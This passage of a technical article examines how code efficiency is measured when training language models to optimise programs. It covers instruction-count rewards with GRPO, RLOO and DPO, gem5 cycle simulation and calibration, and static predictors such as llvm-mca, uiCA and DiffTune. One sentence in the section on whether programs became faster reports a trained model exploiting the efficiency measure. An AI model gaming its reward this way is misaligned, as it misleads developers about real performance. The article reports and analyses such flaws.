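If this would give the best program more than 2 points, the group scales the rewards down so that the best program gets exactly 2. A program that fails a test gets 0, and one in the wrong format gets −1.5.

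With natural logarithms, two programs with 100 million and 90 million instructions receive 1.00 and 1.11 points. Three programs with 100, 50 and 20 million instructions would receive 1.00, 1.69 and 2.61 points before scaling, and 1.00, 1.43 and 2.00 after it. The logarithm makes the reward depend on ratios, so halving the count earns the same reward for a short task as for a long one. It also stops a few very large counts from dominating the training. The formula does not account for changes in CPI, so in the invented example above, solution B would earn 0.22 points more than solution A even though it is slower.

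Every correct program scores at least 1 and every incorrect one at most 0, so an incorrect program can never gain from being fast. But the training algorithm can still give too much weight to small differences between correct programs. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the algorithms the researchers tried, subtracts the average reward of a group of programs from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two programs, rewards of 1.00 and 1.01 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 2. With GRPO, efficiency rose quickly, but correctness fell later in training.

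The RLOO algorithm preserved correctness better. It compares each program's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Rounding the rewards made GRPO behave much like RLOO, which suggests that GRPO had been magnifying tiny differences in the logarithm of the count.

Feng and colleagues also added inputs chosen to produce large differences in instruction count between efficient and inefficient programs. With GRPO, these inputs raised the model's efficiency score from 81.94 to 83.96 on EvalPerf and from 76.90 to 79.15 on another benchmark, Mercury. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper prints identical baseline figures for two different starting models.

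The final method applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then RLOO with the reward based on counts. DPO trains the model to prefer one program from each pair it is shown. In 90% of the pairs the preferred program is the correct one, and in 10% it is the more efficient of two correct ones. The table compares this method with simpler ones, but its DPO row comes from a separate experiment in which half of the pairs were about efficiency.

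| Training method | EvalPerf efficiency | Mercury efficiency | EvalPerf correct | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.60 | 74.80 | 77.50% | 77.20% |
| Imitating the fastest solutions | 77.85 | 66.36 | 79.19% | 83.20% |
| DPO | 87.61 | 72.23 | 81.89% | 85.47% |
| GRPO | 83.96 | 79.15 | 81.39% | 87.50% |
| RLOO | 81.97 | 76.00 | 82.46% | 89.92% |
| Two stages | 88.82 | 79.04 | 84.32% | 90.78% |

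### Did the programs become faster?

EvalPerf scores programs by instruction count, which the model had been trained to lower, so the model's 11-point gain shows that it got better at lowering that count. Some of the gain may not come from better algorithms, because Feng and colleagues found the model exploiting the way they measured efficiency. Mercury compares a program's running time with the times of other solutions. The model's 4.2-point gain on Mercury is the only evidence from measured running time that its programs became faster.

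That evidence is weak. Mercury times each program only once, and Le and colleagues found that the supposedly faster solutions in four benchmarks, including Mercury, were rarely measurably faster. The share of correct programs on Mercury also rose by 13.6 percentage points. If incorrect programs lower the efficiency score, some of the 4.2 points come from more programs being correct rather than from programs running faster.

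Training with DPO on pairs ranked partly by instruction count raised the score on EvalPerf by 10 points but lowered the score on Mercury by 2.6. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of Mercury's problems. On hard problems, the untrained model rarely finds a solution that is both correct and efficient, so its own output contains few good examples to learn from. Using instruction count as a proxy could also be responsible, if some programs with lower counts were not faster. The results can't separate these explanations because the two benchmarks differ in their problems and their measures. Timing the EvalPerf solutions, or counting instructions for the Mercury ones, would help distinguish them.

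"Instruction count" can also mean the number of instructions written in a program rather than the number executed. *Compiler-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose which optimisations a compiler should apply, and in what order, to reduce this count in LLVM's intermediate code. A loop of five instructions that runs a million times counts as five, so the count mainly measures code size.

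### Training on measured time in 2026

Several projects in 2026 used measured running time as the reward instead. *RLPF* (2026) compares a program's median wall-clock time with those of an unoptimised version and an expert's version. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates 64 programs per prompt on one group of machines, then compiles and times them on another.

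Chambon and colleagues reject instruction counts as a reward because they "move away from wall-clock time". Timings on their training machines were unusable, so they moved the tests to a separate, isolated service and corrected for gradual changes in its speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96. They also generated larger tests. With these, 48.2% of problems had a wide enough range of running times for training, compared with at most 3.8% with the original tests.

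Before Chambon and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for speed, 30.7% of its programs were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. After training, 50.4% were. This improvement shows that noise, the main argument for using instruction counts, need not rule out training on measured time. It does not show that time is a better reward than instruction count, because Chambon and colleagues did not train a model on counts for comparison.

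Benchmarks can also measure time if their designers choose the problems carefully. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by the running time, memory and energy use of their correct programs. It compares two programs only if they solve the same problem in the same language, so differences between problems cannot inflate the results. But more than half of the 1,973 LeetCode problems considered were unsuitable, because LeetCode's timings were unreliable or the solutions ran too quickly or at too similar a speed. The minimum typical running time was 10 milliseconds. EvalPerf requires only 10,000 instructions, which would take about 3 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle.

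## Simulating processor cycles with gem5

A cycle-level simulation accounts for changes in cycles per instruction (CPI), which an instruction count does not, by calculating when each instruction would run on a particular processor. The best-known open-source simulator of this kind is gem5, which combines two academic simulators, m5 and GEMS.

gem5's main users are computer architects, according to Lowe-Power, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *The gem5 Simulator*. The designers of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used it, for example. Architects usually run the same program on different simulated processors, so an error that affects all of those processors equally does little harm. Code optimisation compares different programs on one processor. It therefore needs gem5's errors to be similar from one program to the next.

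### From a program to a cycle count

A user gives gem5 a compiled program and a Python configuration script that describes the processor, including the size and speed of each cache, the type of memory and how many instructions the processor can fetch per cycle. The user also chooses how much detail to simulate. gem5's "simple" processor models run faster but are less realistic. Its most detailed model, O3, simulates an out-of-order processor, which starts each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting.

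An x86 instruction can add a number in memory to a register, one of the processor's own storage slots. To simulate this instruction in the O3 model, gem5 fetches it from a simulated instruction cache, guided by a simulated branch predictor, then splits it into micro-operations, here a load and an addition. A step called renaming gives each result its own physical register, so that unrelated calculations that use the same register name don't have to wait for each other.

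The micro-operations then wait in a queue. The load can start once its address is ready, and the addition once the load has delivered the number. Later instructions may run before both. The load requests the number from a simulated data cache, which returns it after a fixed delay, such as four cycles, if it is there. Otherwise the request goes on to larger, slower caches and finally to simulated main memory. *O3CPU*, the gem5 developers' description of the model, states that finished instructions retire in their original order. If the branch predictor guessed wrong, gem5 discards the instructions that followed the branch and fetches the correct ones.

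gem5 keeps track of time with a queue of future events. A cache that needs four cycles to answer schedules its reply four cycles ahead, and the simulated clock moves from one event to the next. The cycle count is the reading on this clock when the program ends.

This method captures the delays caused by dependent instructions. Suppose a processor can complete four additions per cycle and each addition takes one cycle. A thousand independent additions then take about 250 cycles, but if each addition needs the previous result, they take at least 1,000.

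A guide by gem5's developers describes a simulated run of a tiny program that executes 6,225 instructions, or 11,204 micro-operations. The run took 57,467 cycles on a simulated 1 GHz processor, or about 57 microseconds. That is 9.2 cycles per instruction, probably because such a short program spends much of its run loading code and data for the first time. Of 2,074 data accesses, 133 missed the cache, and each miss took 108 cycles on average.

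In another run in the guide, the same numbers of instructions and micro-operations took 490 microseconds, 8.5 times as long, probably because the simulated processor had no caches. A cycle count therefore cannot be interpreted without the configuration that produced it. gem5 writes every setting, including defaults, to a file, which the guide recommends checking after each run.

### Simulating the operating system or replacing it

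gem5 can run a program in two ways. In full-system mode, it simulates a whole computer, including devices, and starts an unmodified operating system such as Linux. The program then runs on that system, and the operating system's work takes simulated time.

In system-call emulation mode, gem5 simulates only the program's own code and its libraries. When the program makes a system call, such as one to read a file, gem5 handles the call itself instead of simulating an operating system. In teaching material for gem5, Lowe-Power recommends this mode to people who want extra speed and don't need to study the operating system. It is also easier to set up, because the user doesn't have to describe all the devices of a real computer.

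The disadvantage is that system calls, device accesses and some delays in translating memory addresses take no simulated time. Lowe-Power and colleagues advise researchers to make sure these omissions will not change their results. The omissions should matter little for a program that mostly calculates with data already in memory, and more for one that reads large files or often allocates more memory.

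### Accuracy without calibration

In *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis*, Dutilleul, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) compared gem5's cycle counts with those of a real Intel Skylake server processor. They took the 30 small numerical programs in the PolyBench collection and used automatic tools to restructure their loops in different ways, which is close to what an optimiser does. This produced 410 variants. They discarded 147 because the changes had not affected the compiled code and another 35 because they took more than an hour in gem5, which left 228.

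The group configured the O3 model to match the Skylake processor's known characteristics as closely as possible, but did not tune it to match measured results. gem5's cycle counts had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 87.28%.

An optimiser may still be able to use such estimates, because speedup is a ratio. Let *e* be a program's simulated cycle count divided by its real one. Then:

simulated speedup = real speedup × (*e* of the old version ÷ *e* of the new version)

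If gem5 overestimates the runtime of both versions of a program by 87%, the errors cancel and the simulated speedup is correct. But if it overestimates the old version by 90% and the new one by 75%, a change that doesn't affect runtime on real hardware will look like an 8.6% speedup.

Dutilleul and colleagues also tested whether gem5 ranked the programs correctly by speed, and report a Kendall's tau of 0.84. They define tau as the fraction of pairs whose order is preserved, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would mean that gem5 ordered 84% of pairs correctly. Kendall's tau is usually the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and ranges from −1 to 1. If they used the usual formula, gem5 ordered 92% of pairs correctly. If they used their stated definition, the usual tau would be 0.68. The 228 variants form 25,878 pairs, so gem5 put about 4,100 pairs in the wrong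 order by the stated definition, or about 2,100 by the usual one.

Even the higher figure is weak evidence of how well gem5 compares two versions of the same program. If the variants were spread evenly over the 30 original programs, only about 3% of the pairs would compare versions of the same program. The rest would compare different programs, which can be easy to order, as with COFFE's correlations. gem5 could get every same-program pair wrong and still order 92% of all pairs correctly.

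Dutilleul and colleagues give two reasons for the large cycle errors. First, gem5 splits instructions into micro-operations in the same way for every x86 processor, although real processors differ. Its micro-operation counts had a MAPE of 52.63%. Second, gem5 does not simulate the micro-op cache, which stores decoded instructions so that the processor doesn't have to decode them again when a loop repeats. As a result, the simulated processor supplies instructions too slowly. Both errors probably affect some programs more than others. Leaving out the micro-op cache, for example, should matter most for loops that run quickly enough to be limited by decoding.

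The same group developed Gus, a simpler simulator that assigns each instruction fixed timings taken from measurements on real processors. On this test, Gus had a cycle MAPE of 14.56% and a tau of 0.92, and it ran about 11 times as fast as gem5. This suggests that accurate instruction timings can matter more than simulating each pipeline stage in detail, at least for regular numerical loops. PolyBench has few of the unpredictable branches and scattered memory accesses found in many other programs, so the comparison may not hold for those programs.

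The test also excluded modern vector instructions. Version 24.0 of gem5 supports x86 vector instructions only up to SSE, an older set that works on 128 bits at a time, so the group compiled everything for SSE. An optimiser that uses this version of gem5 can't score an x86 program that uses 256-bit AVX instructions, even if those instructions make it faster.

### Correct settings can give wrong results

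Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its results match a reference, usually a real processor. In 2019, Akram and Sawalha calibrated gem5 against a Haswell Intel Core i7 (*Validation of the gem5 Simulator for x86 Architectures*). They used 21 microbenchmarks, tiny programs that each test one aspect of a processor, and compared instructions per cycle (IPC), the inverse of CPI.

| Type of microbenchmark | Number | IPC error before | IPC error after |
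|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 4 | 39% | 9% |
| Chains of dependent instructions | 6 | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 458% | 0.5% |
| Memory access | 6 | 38.7% | 7.7% |

The average error across the four categories fell from 136% to less than 6%. Most of the original error came from arithmetic, where gem5 treated floating-point multiplications and divisions as additions. The uncorrected simulator would therefore have shown an optimiser little benefit from avoiding slow divisions.

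Some errors came from copying correct values from the real processor into gem5. Haswell's instruction cache takes four cycles to respond but can accept new requests while it works on earlier ones. gem5's fetch stage waits for each reply before it sends another request, so a four-cycle delay made it fetch far too slowly. Akram and Sawalha set the delay to one cycle and added the remaining cycles later in the pipeline. In one branch test, this change tripled the number of instructions per cycle (IPC).

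Another error, in the branch predictor, caused extra cache misses. A microbenchmark repeatedly read an array that exactly filled the 32-kilobyte data cache, so its reads should rarely have missed. At the end of each pass, gem5 wrongly predicted that the loop would continue and fetched one block beyond the array. That block pushed out part of the array, causing more misses on the next pass. gem5 recorded 120 misses per thousand instructions, compared with 0.1 on the real processor. Akram and Sawalha fixed this by adding a predictor that recognises when a loop will end.

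These cases suggest why accurate cache sizes and delays were not enough in the Skylake test. Users can correct some faults by changing the configuration, but others require changes to gem5's code. Researchers who report only that they "used gem5 configured as a Skylake processor" may therefore get quite different results from one another.

### From microbenchmarks to real programs

Akram and Sawalha left realistic programs for later work, so their 6% error applies only to the microbenchmarks they used for calibration. Error on microbenchmarks can be a poor guide to error on larger programs. In *Nugget*, Qiu, Samani and Lowe-Power (2025) built a gem5 model of the Ampere Altra, an Arm server processor, and tuned it until the error in cycles was below 5% on many microbenchmarks. On the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of scientific programs, some errors exceeded 600%.

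Qiu and colleagues explain that a microbenchmark tests only a small part of a processor's behaviour, while a real program makes many parts interact. Compilers can also remove the code that a microbenchmark is meant to test, because nothing uses that code's results. The simulator may then match the hardware on a test that no longer measures anything relevant.

To find the cause of the errors, the group took 234 short sections from real programs and compared gem5's statistics for each with the processor's counters. gem5 simulated the wrong number of data-cache accesses, which a wrong count of memory operations could explain in more than 97% of the sections. The sections with the largest errors heavily used Arm instructions that load or store two values at once. gem5 split each of these into more memory operations than the real processor did. When the group counted each paired instruction as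 one operation, gem5's totals closely matched the hardware's.

This error could mislead an optimiser. Compilers use paired instructions to save work, but gem5 timed them almost as if they were separate instructions. A change that created more pairs would therefore look less useful in gem5 than it is on the real processor.

### Calibration in 2026

Two projects in 2026 calibrated gem5 against open-source processors by comparing it with simulations of the processors' register-transfer-level (RTL) designs rather than with finished chips. An RTL design is the detailed description from which engineers make the chip. Simulating it is slower than running a gem5 model, but it shows exactly what the processor does in each cycle.

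Zhen and Bao (2026), in *Benchmarking for Single Feature Attribution with Microarchitecture Cliffs*, calibrated a version of gem5 against XiangShan, a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Each of their tests puts increasing pressure on a single processor feature. To measure the reorder buffer, which holds unfinished instructions, a test starts a slow load and places more and more quick instructions behind it. The running time stays the same until the buffer is full and then rises. gem5's buffer had 320 entries, while the real design has 160 and can sometimes pack several instructions into one entry.

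After calibration, the average error on these tests fell from 59.2% to 1.4%. The errors on the SPEC CPU benchmarks also fell, but not as far:

| SPEC programs | Before | After correcting settings | After also correcting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, 2006 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| Floating-point, 2006 | 23.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Integer, 2017 | 19.3% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Floating-point, 2017 | 28.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |

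Correcting the settings removed most of the error in only one of the four groups. In the other three, adding or correcting features in gem5's code reduced the error more.

gem5 can estimate a program's total running time more accurately and still mispredict the effect of a change. Before calibration, it predicted that a feature for reordering memory accesses would make the video encoder h264ref 48.9% faster on average. After calibration, the predicted gain was 0.87%, very close to the result from the RTL design, but gem5's estimate of h264ref's total running time became less accurate. Zhen and Bao explain that errors in opposite directions had previously cancelled out. The same could happen when an optimiser edits a program. If the original version uses two features whose timing gem5 misestimates in opposite directions, its total may be right, but after an edit removes one of them, the other's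 error will no longer be cancelled out.

*BOOMerang* (Hermida-Rivera, Toubes et al., 2026) used AI agents to automate calibration against BOOM, another open-source RISC-V processor. In each round, an agent read BOOM's design, compared BOOM's IPC with gem5's on a set of training programs, and edited gem5's code and configuration to reduce the difference. The researchers then tested the resulting simulator on programs the agent could not see.

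At first, the training set contained 36 microbenchmarks. Error on these kept falling, but error on the hidden programs soon stopped improving. The group then had agents write 50 more tests designed to expose differences between gem5 and BOOM, but these did not help. Error on the hidden programs began to fall substantially only after the group added 22 longer and more varied programs to the training set. This supports Qiu and colleagues' view that calibration needs to include realistic code.

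The final version of the system started again from the standard gem5 model and took less than two days and about $1,560 of language-model use. The typical difference in IPC was 2.8% across all programs and 3.6% on hidden SPEC samples. Calibration once took specialists a long time, so this is much cheaper. A much smaller language model that can run on a laptop brought the difference down to about 15% for $45.

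Both projects could inspect the processor design they wanted to model. Intel and AMD do not publish their designs, so calibrating gem5 to an ordinary PC would require measurements and reverse engineering. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues suggest that their method could use measurements from a finished chip, but they tested it only against BOOM's RTL design, with an idealised, fast main memory, so their 3.6% error is not relative to real hardware.

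Even a low average error may also be too large for some uses. If gem5 overestimates the running time of one version of a program by 3% and underestimates the other by 3%, the speedup will be wrong by about 6%. That hardly matters for an edit that halves the running time, but it could make an edit that saves 2% look like a slowdown. Two versions of the same program will often have similar errors, so the risk may be smaller, but none of these calibration studies compared simulated and real speedups for edits to the same program.

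### What simulation costs

In the Skylake test, gem5 simulated 0.11 million instructions per second on average. At that speed, a billion instructions take:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 110,000 ≈ 9,100 seconds, or about 2.5 hours

A 3 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle runs a billion instructions in a third of a second. Simulating them in gem5 takes much longer, though the speed varies with the simulated processor and the computer running gem5. A user of the gem5-users mailing list (2021) needed almost 19 hours to simulate 5.4 billion instructions, or about 80,000 per second. Making a model more accurate can slow it further. In the BOOM project, gem5's speed fell from a peak of about 335,000 simulated cycles per second to about 250,000 as the agents added detail to the model.

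Simulation quickly becomes impractical as programs get larger. Some of the NAS benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues simulated had not finished after two weeks, even with small inputs. The floating-point programs in the 2017 SPEC suite's speed tests execute 21.8 trillion instructions on average. Even gem5's fastest purely simulated mode, which runs about a million instructions per second without modelling the pipeline, would take around 250 days to execute that many.

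Architects often shorten simulation time by sampling. They analyse a whole program once, choose short sections that represent its different phases, and simulate only those in detail. This works well for testing the same program on many processors. It is less useful for code optimisation, because most methods tie the samples to one compiled program, and every edit produces a new one. Qiu and colleagues' method can reuse samples after recompilation, but only if the program's intermediate code, the form between source code and machine instructions, keeps the same structure. An edit that replaces an algorithm would usually require new samples. Sampling also adds its own error, which could hide a small improvement.

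An optimiser that has to score thousands of programs will therefore usually simulate short runs from beginning to end. Suppose it allows two minutes for each simulation. At the speed in the Skylake test, the limit is:

120 × 110,000 = 13.2 million instructions

On a 3 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle, this is only 4.4 milliseconds of work. Each of Python Speed's test programs executes 1.7 billion instructions and would take more than four hours to simulate. Running simulations in parallel would let an optimiser score more programs in the same time, but each program would still have to fit within the limit.

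Such limits probably favour inputs too small to strain the caches much. This is an inference from the speed of simulation, and none of these studies tested it directly. If a program uses 100 instructions for each four-byte number, it can process 132,000 numbers in 13.2 million instructions. Those numbers occupy about 0.5 megabytes, so they would all fit in the Ampere Altra's one-megabyte second-level cache. A thousand times as many numbers would not fit in any of the processor's caches, and the program might be waiting for main memory much of the time.

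A test designer can still strain the caches within the limit, for example by making a program jump around a large array with few instructions between accesses, but tests written to check correctness rarely do this. On a small input, a program that reads its data sequentially may get almost the same cycle count as one that reads it at random, even if gem5 models the caches perfectly. An optimiser would then gain little by choosing the sequential version, which could be several times faster on a large input.

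## Predicting cycles from instruction latencies without running the code

Simulating a short instruction sequence in gem5 can take minutes, which is too slow for a search that tries thousands of them. The optimiser can instead estimate each sequence's cycle count from published data on how the processor handles each instruction. The code never runs, so the optimiser needs neither test inputs nor the processor.

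The data list each instruction's latency, its throughput and the execution ports it can use. Latency is the number of cycles until another instruction can use the result. Throughput is the number of instructions of that kind the processor can start per cycle when none depends on another. An execution port is the entrance to a group of calculating circuits, and each port accepts at most one micro-operation per cycle. An instruction can have both a long latency and a high throughput. For example, an adder may take four cycles to deliver a result and still accept a new addition every cycle, because it works on several additions at once, each at a different stage.

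### Why latencies cannot simply be added up

The simplest estimate is the sum of the instructions' latencies, which the superoptimiser STOKE uses to guide its search. The sum would be correct for a processor that finished each instruction before starting the next. Modern processors overlap instructions, and how much they can overlap them depends on which instructions need the results of others.

Suppose a program adds 1,024 floating-point numbers on a processor with one adder, which has a latency of four cycles and can start one addition per cycle. If the program keeps a single running total, each addition must wait for the previous one to finish, so the sum takes about 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 cycles.

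A second version keeps four totals and adds each new number to the next total in turn. While an addition to one total is in progress, the adder can start additions to the other three. Each total receives 256 additions, so these take about 256 × 4 = 1,024 cycles. Combining the totals takes three more additions, two of which can overlap, so this step adds about 8 cycles.

| Version | Additions | Sum of latencies | Approximate real cycles |
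|---|---|---|---|
| One total | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Four totals | 1,027 | 4,108 | 1,032 |

The second version is almost four times as fast, but the latency sum ranks it 0.3% worse. (Floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the two results may differ in their last digits. Compilers usually make this change only if the programmer allows it.)

Dutilleul and colleagues describe a loop with the same problem on a recent Intel processor. It ran at 12.8 billion floating-point operations per second, a twelfth of the theoretical peak. Intel's standard profiling method attributed much of the slowdown to memory, but moving one of the loads out of the inner loop did not change the speed. Each multiply-and-add instruction had to wait four cycles for the previous one's result, and the loads had been running during those waits. The researchers calculated that the loop could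 have included up to seven more loads without slowing down. A sum of latencies would have predicted that removing the load would speed up the loop and that adding seven would slow it severely.

### Following instructions through the pipeline

llvm-mca, a tool that comes with the LLVM compiler, takes these overlaps into account. It works on a basic block, a straight run of instructions with no branch into or out of its middle, and simulates 100 repetitions of it. Renda, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DiffTune*, describe its four stages. The dispatch stage admits a limited number of micro-operations per cycle (four on Intel's Haswell processors) to a buffer of fixed size. In the issue stage, each instruction waits until its inputs are ready and the ports it needs are free. The execute stage then occupies those ports for a set number of cycles, and the retire stage releases the buffer space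 in the original program order.

Every step needs numbers, such as each instruction's latency, its micro-operations and the ports they occupy. For the 837 instructions in the group's Haswell data, llvm-mca has 11,265 parameters. LLVM's developers enter them by hand, using Intel's documentation and published measurements.

llvm-mca leaves out the front end, the part of the processor that fetches instructions and decodes them into micro-operations. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, built a simulator that includes it. On the Intel processors they studied, the front end reads code in 16-byte pieces and finds the start of up to five instructions per cycle. It then decodes up to four per cycle, but only one of its four decoders can handle an instruction that needs several micro-operations. A loop usually avoids this work after its first pass, thanks to the micro-op cache that gem5 leaves out.

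uiCA also models several shortcuts. The processor can merge some arithmetic instructions with the jump that follows, for example, and can copy one register to another without using a port. Intel documents few of these details, so Abel and Reineke worked them out by timing tiny test programs.

uiCA's accuracy depends heavily on how it models the processor's front end and assigns instructions to ports. On an Intel Cascade Lake processor, its average error for loops was 0.65%. The error rose to 6.23% when Abel and Reineke gave the model an unlimited front end, and to 12.20% when they restored the front end but assigned ports at random from the possible ones.

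Detailed simulation has a price: uiCA takes about 105 milliseconds per block, and llvm-mca about 36. Abel, Sharma and Reineke (2023), in *FACILE*, replaced the simulation with a formula. They calculate how many cycles each part of the processor would need for one repetition of the block if nothing else held it up, then take the largest number. For a block repeated without a loop, the formula is:

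cycles = max(finding instructions, decoding, issuing, ports, dependencies)

Under the port limit, *u* micro-operations that can run only on a particular set of *p* ports need at least *u* ÷ *p* cycles. For the dependency limit, Facile finds the chain of instructions leading from one repetition to the next that has the highest latency per repetition.

The running-totals example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose each pass through the loop adds four numbers. With one adder, the port limit is 4 ÷ 1 = 4 cycles in both versions. With one total, the four additions form a single chain, so each pass takes 4 × 4 = 16 cycles. With four totals, each chain gains one addition per pass, so the dependency limit is 4 cycles and the pass takes 4. Over 256 passes, that gives the 4,096 and 1,024 cycles calculated above. A second adder would lower the port limit to 2 cycles but would not speed up either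 version, because the dependency limits would still be 16 and 4 cycles.

Ithemal is a neural network trained on measured times for a large collection of blocks, and it uses no description of the processor. It turns the name and operands of each instruction into lists of numbers, combines these into one list per instruction and then one for the whole block, and converts that last list into a predicted time. Ithemal takes about 10 milliseconds per block, and Facile is nearly a hundred times faster. Facile also identifies which limit is holding the block back, while Ithemal outputs only the predicted time.

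### Accuracy on compiled code

Researchers usually test these predictors on BHive, a collection of more than 300,000 basic blocks, each with a measured time, taken from databases, compilers, machine-learning libraries and other software. The blocks are short, with a median length of three instructions in the version that Renda and colleagues used.

Abel and Reineke first compared existing tools with BHive's published times for Intel's Skylake processors. llvm-mca version 10 had an average error (MAPE) of 27.91% and a Kendall's tau of 0.7832, which would mean that it put about 89% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. To judge whether this was good, they tried a much simpler formula:

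cycles = max(*n* ÷ 4, *r* ÷ 2, *w*)

Here *n* is the number of instructions, *r* the number of memory reads and *w* the number of memory writes. The formula had an error of 17.21%, well below llvm-mca's, and a tau of 0.7719.

The simple formula ignores latencies and dependencies, so it cannot predict that code with four totals runs faster than code with one. It still ranks BHive's blocks almost as well as llvm-mca does, probably because counting instructions is enough to order many pairs of unrelated blocks. As in the gem5 test on Skylake, a high tau is therefore weak evidence that a model can rank two versions of the same code.

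Many earlier comparisons were also unfair because "throughput" had two meanings. It usually refers to the average number of cycles per repetition of a basic block, so lower is better, but the block can repeat either as the body of a loop or as many copies placed one after another. The processor has to decode every copy, while it can reuse decoded micro-operations in a loop. Abel and Reineke give an example that takes 3.44 cycles per repetition on Skylake as a series of copies but one cycle as a loop, even though the loop contains an additional instruction.

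BHive timed each basic block by running several copies of it in a row. Ithemal was trained on measurements of the same kind, while tools such as IACA, Intel's discontinued predictor, were designed for loops. Ithemal scored better partly because it predicted the quantity that BHive measured.

Some of the measurements were also wrong. Skylake can run at most two memory instructions of the same type per cycle, so a block that contains a memory instruction needs at least half a cycle. Almost 20,000 of BHive's published times were below this limit. Abel and Reineke re-measured the blocks as copies and as loops, and removed those that broke the predictors' assumptions. The table shows each tool's error on Skylake, with Kendall's tau in brackets. The simple formula has slightly different terms for loops.

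| Predictor | Original BHive times | New times, copies | New times, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 17.21% (0.7719) | 17.28% (0.7228) | 10.03% (0.7999) |
| llvm-mca 10 | 27.91% (0.7832) | 15.61% (0.7258) | 12.01% (0.8015) |
| Ithemal | 9.51% (0.8523) | 8.28% (0.8172) | 13.66% (0.7582) |
| uiCA | – | 0.45% (0.9798) | 0.38% (0.9895) |
| Facile | – | 0.69% (0.9753) | 1.08% (0.9752) |

llvm-mca's error fell from 27.91% to 15.61% without any change to llvm-mca. Ithemal was more accurate than llvm-mca for copies and less accurate for loops. uiCA and Facile were far more accurate than either in both cases, and their tau values are too high for instruction counting to explain. However, the revised test leaves out blocks with divisions or square roots, and many in which two memory addresses might or might not coincide. An optimiser that works on such code cannot rely on errors of around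 1%.

### Fitting llvm-mca to measurements

Accurate latencies do not necessarily make a model accurate. Renda and colleagues report that llvm-mca's error for Haswell was 25.0% with its standard latencies, but 103% with the lowest latency measured for each instruction, 150% with the median and 218% with the highest. An instruction can have several latencies, depending on which input arrives last and which result the next instruction needs, but llvm-mca uses only one.

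The group's system, DiffTune, therefore chose parameters by how well llvm-mca's final predictions matched BHive's measured times. Trying every combination was impossible. The usual method for training neural networks did not apply directly either, because it depends on calculating how a small change in each parameter affects the result, while llvm-mca accepts only whole numbers and its predictions change in jumps.

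DiffTune ran llvm-mca with many random sets of parameters and trained a modified version of Ithemal to imitate it. This model's predictions change smoothly with the parameters, so DiffTune could adjust the parameters step by step until the predictions came close to the measured times. It then rounded the parameters and put them into llvm-mca.

Fitting llvm-mca lowered its average error across four processors from 30.0% to 24.6%. But tau, which measures how well the predictions order the blocks, fell on all four, for example from 0.783 to 0.745 on Haswell. The fitted version was therefore worse at the ordering that an optimiser needs.

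Some of the fitted values also made no physical sense. For example, an instruction that adds a register to a number in memory takes 5.97 cycles when repeated on the same location, because each addition needs the previous result. llvm-mca did not model this dependency and predicted 1.09 cycles. No parameter could correct this, so DiffTune raised the instruction's latency to 62 cycles, which brought the prediction up to only 1.64. llvm-mca would then predict extremely slow execution for any code where it did model a dependency on this instruction's result.

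DiffTune also gave a latency of zero to an instruction that combines two registers with the logical operation XOR. Compilers mostly use it to set a register to zero by combining the register with itself, which Intel processors do without any calculation. The instruction was used this way in 4,047 of the 4,218 cases in the data, so a latency of zero was usually a good value, but it was too low for the other 171, which required a real calculation.

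Ritter and Hack (2022) report in *AnICA* that Abel later found a very simple set of parameters that predicted BHive's times better than DiffTune's did. Abel and colleagues compared the two sets of parameters on the revised Skylake measurements, using the version of llvm-mca that DiffTune was based on.

| Parameters in llvm-mca 8 | Copies | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.39% (0.7434) | 11.98% (0.8021) |
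| Abel's simple set | 12.02% (0.7933) | 15.63% (0.8020) |
| DiffTune | 24.48% (0.6626) | 104.88% (0.6426) |

DiffTune was trained on copies, and its predictions for loops were off by more than 100% on average. Abel's parameters gave more accurate predictions than the standard ones for copies, but not for loops. Neither method could add the parts of the processor that llvm-mca lacks. uiCA models those parts, and its error was below 0.5% for both copies and loops.

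### What the predictors assume about memory and branches

All of these predictors assume that every memory access hits the nearest cache, that the processor never mispredicts a branch, that no interrupt occurs, and that the block repeats long enough to reach a steady state. Abel and Reineke point out that real programs do not always meet these conditions, and that a programmer has to check them separately.

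Assuming that all data is in the cache can make other parts of a model irrelevant. In llvm-mca's Haswell model, every buffer size above 70 micro-operations gave the same average error, because the buffer almost never filled up without long waits for main memory. On a real processor, a large buffer lets work continue during those waits.

Like an instruction count, a static predictor therefore cannot distinguish reading memory in order from reading it at random. It also does not predict how often each block runs, so to score a whole program, an optimiser has to multiply each block's predicted cycles by a count that is either taken from a test run or guessed.

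Memory accesses make cycles hard to predict even when all the data is in the nearest cache. If one instruction writes to an address held in one register and the next reads from an address held in another, the read must wait for the write only if the two addresses are the same, and it is often impossible to tell from the code alone whether they are. Dutilleul and colleagues' simulator, Gus, avoids this problem by running the program and tracking the addresses it actually uses, but it needs test inputs to do so, as gem5 does.

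### Searching for disagreements

Ritter and Hack built AnICA to find where predictors differ. It generates random blocks of up to five instructions, runs two predictors on each block, and keeps the blocks whose predictions differ by more than half of their average. It then removes as many instructions as it can from each of these while keeping the difference above that threshold.

Next, AnICA tries to generalise the example. It loosens one condition at a time, for instance by allowing any arithmetic instruction where the original had an addition, and generates 100 new blocks that fit. If the predictors disagree on all 100, it keeps the looser condition. Otherwise, it restores the old one and tries another. The resulting description might be "any instruction that reads and writes the same memory location", which is more useful to a developer than a list of thousands of blocks.

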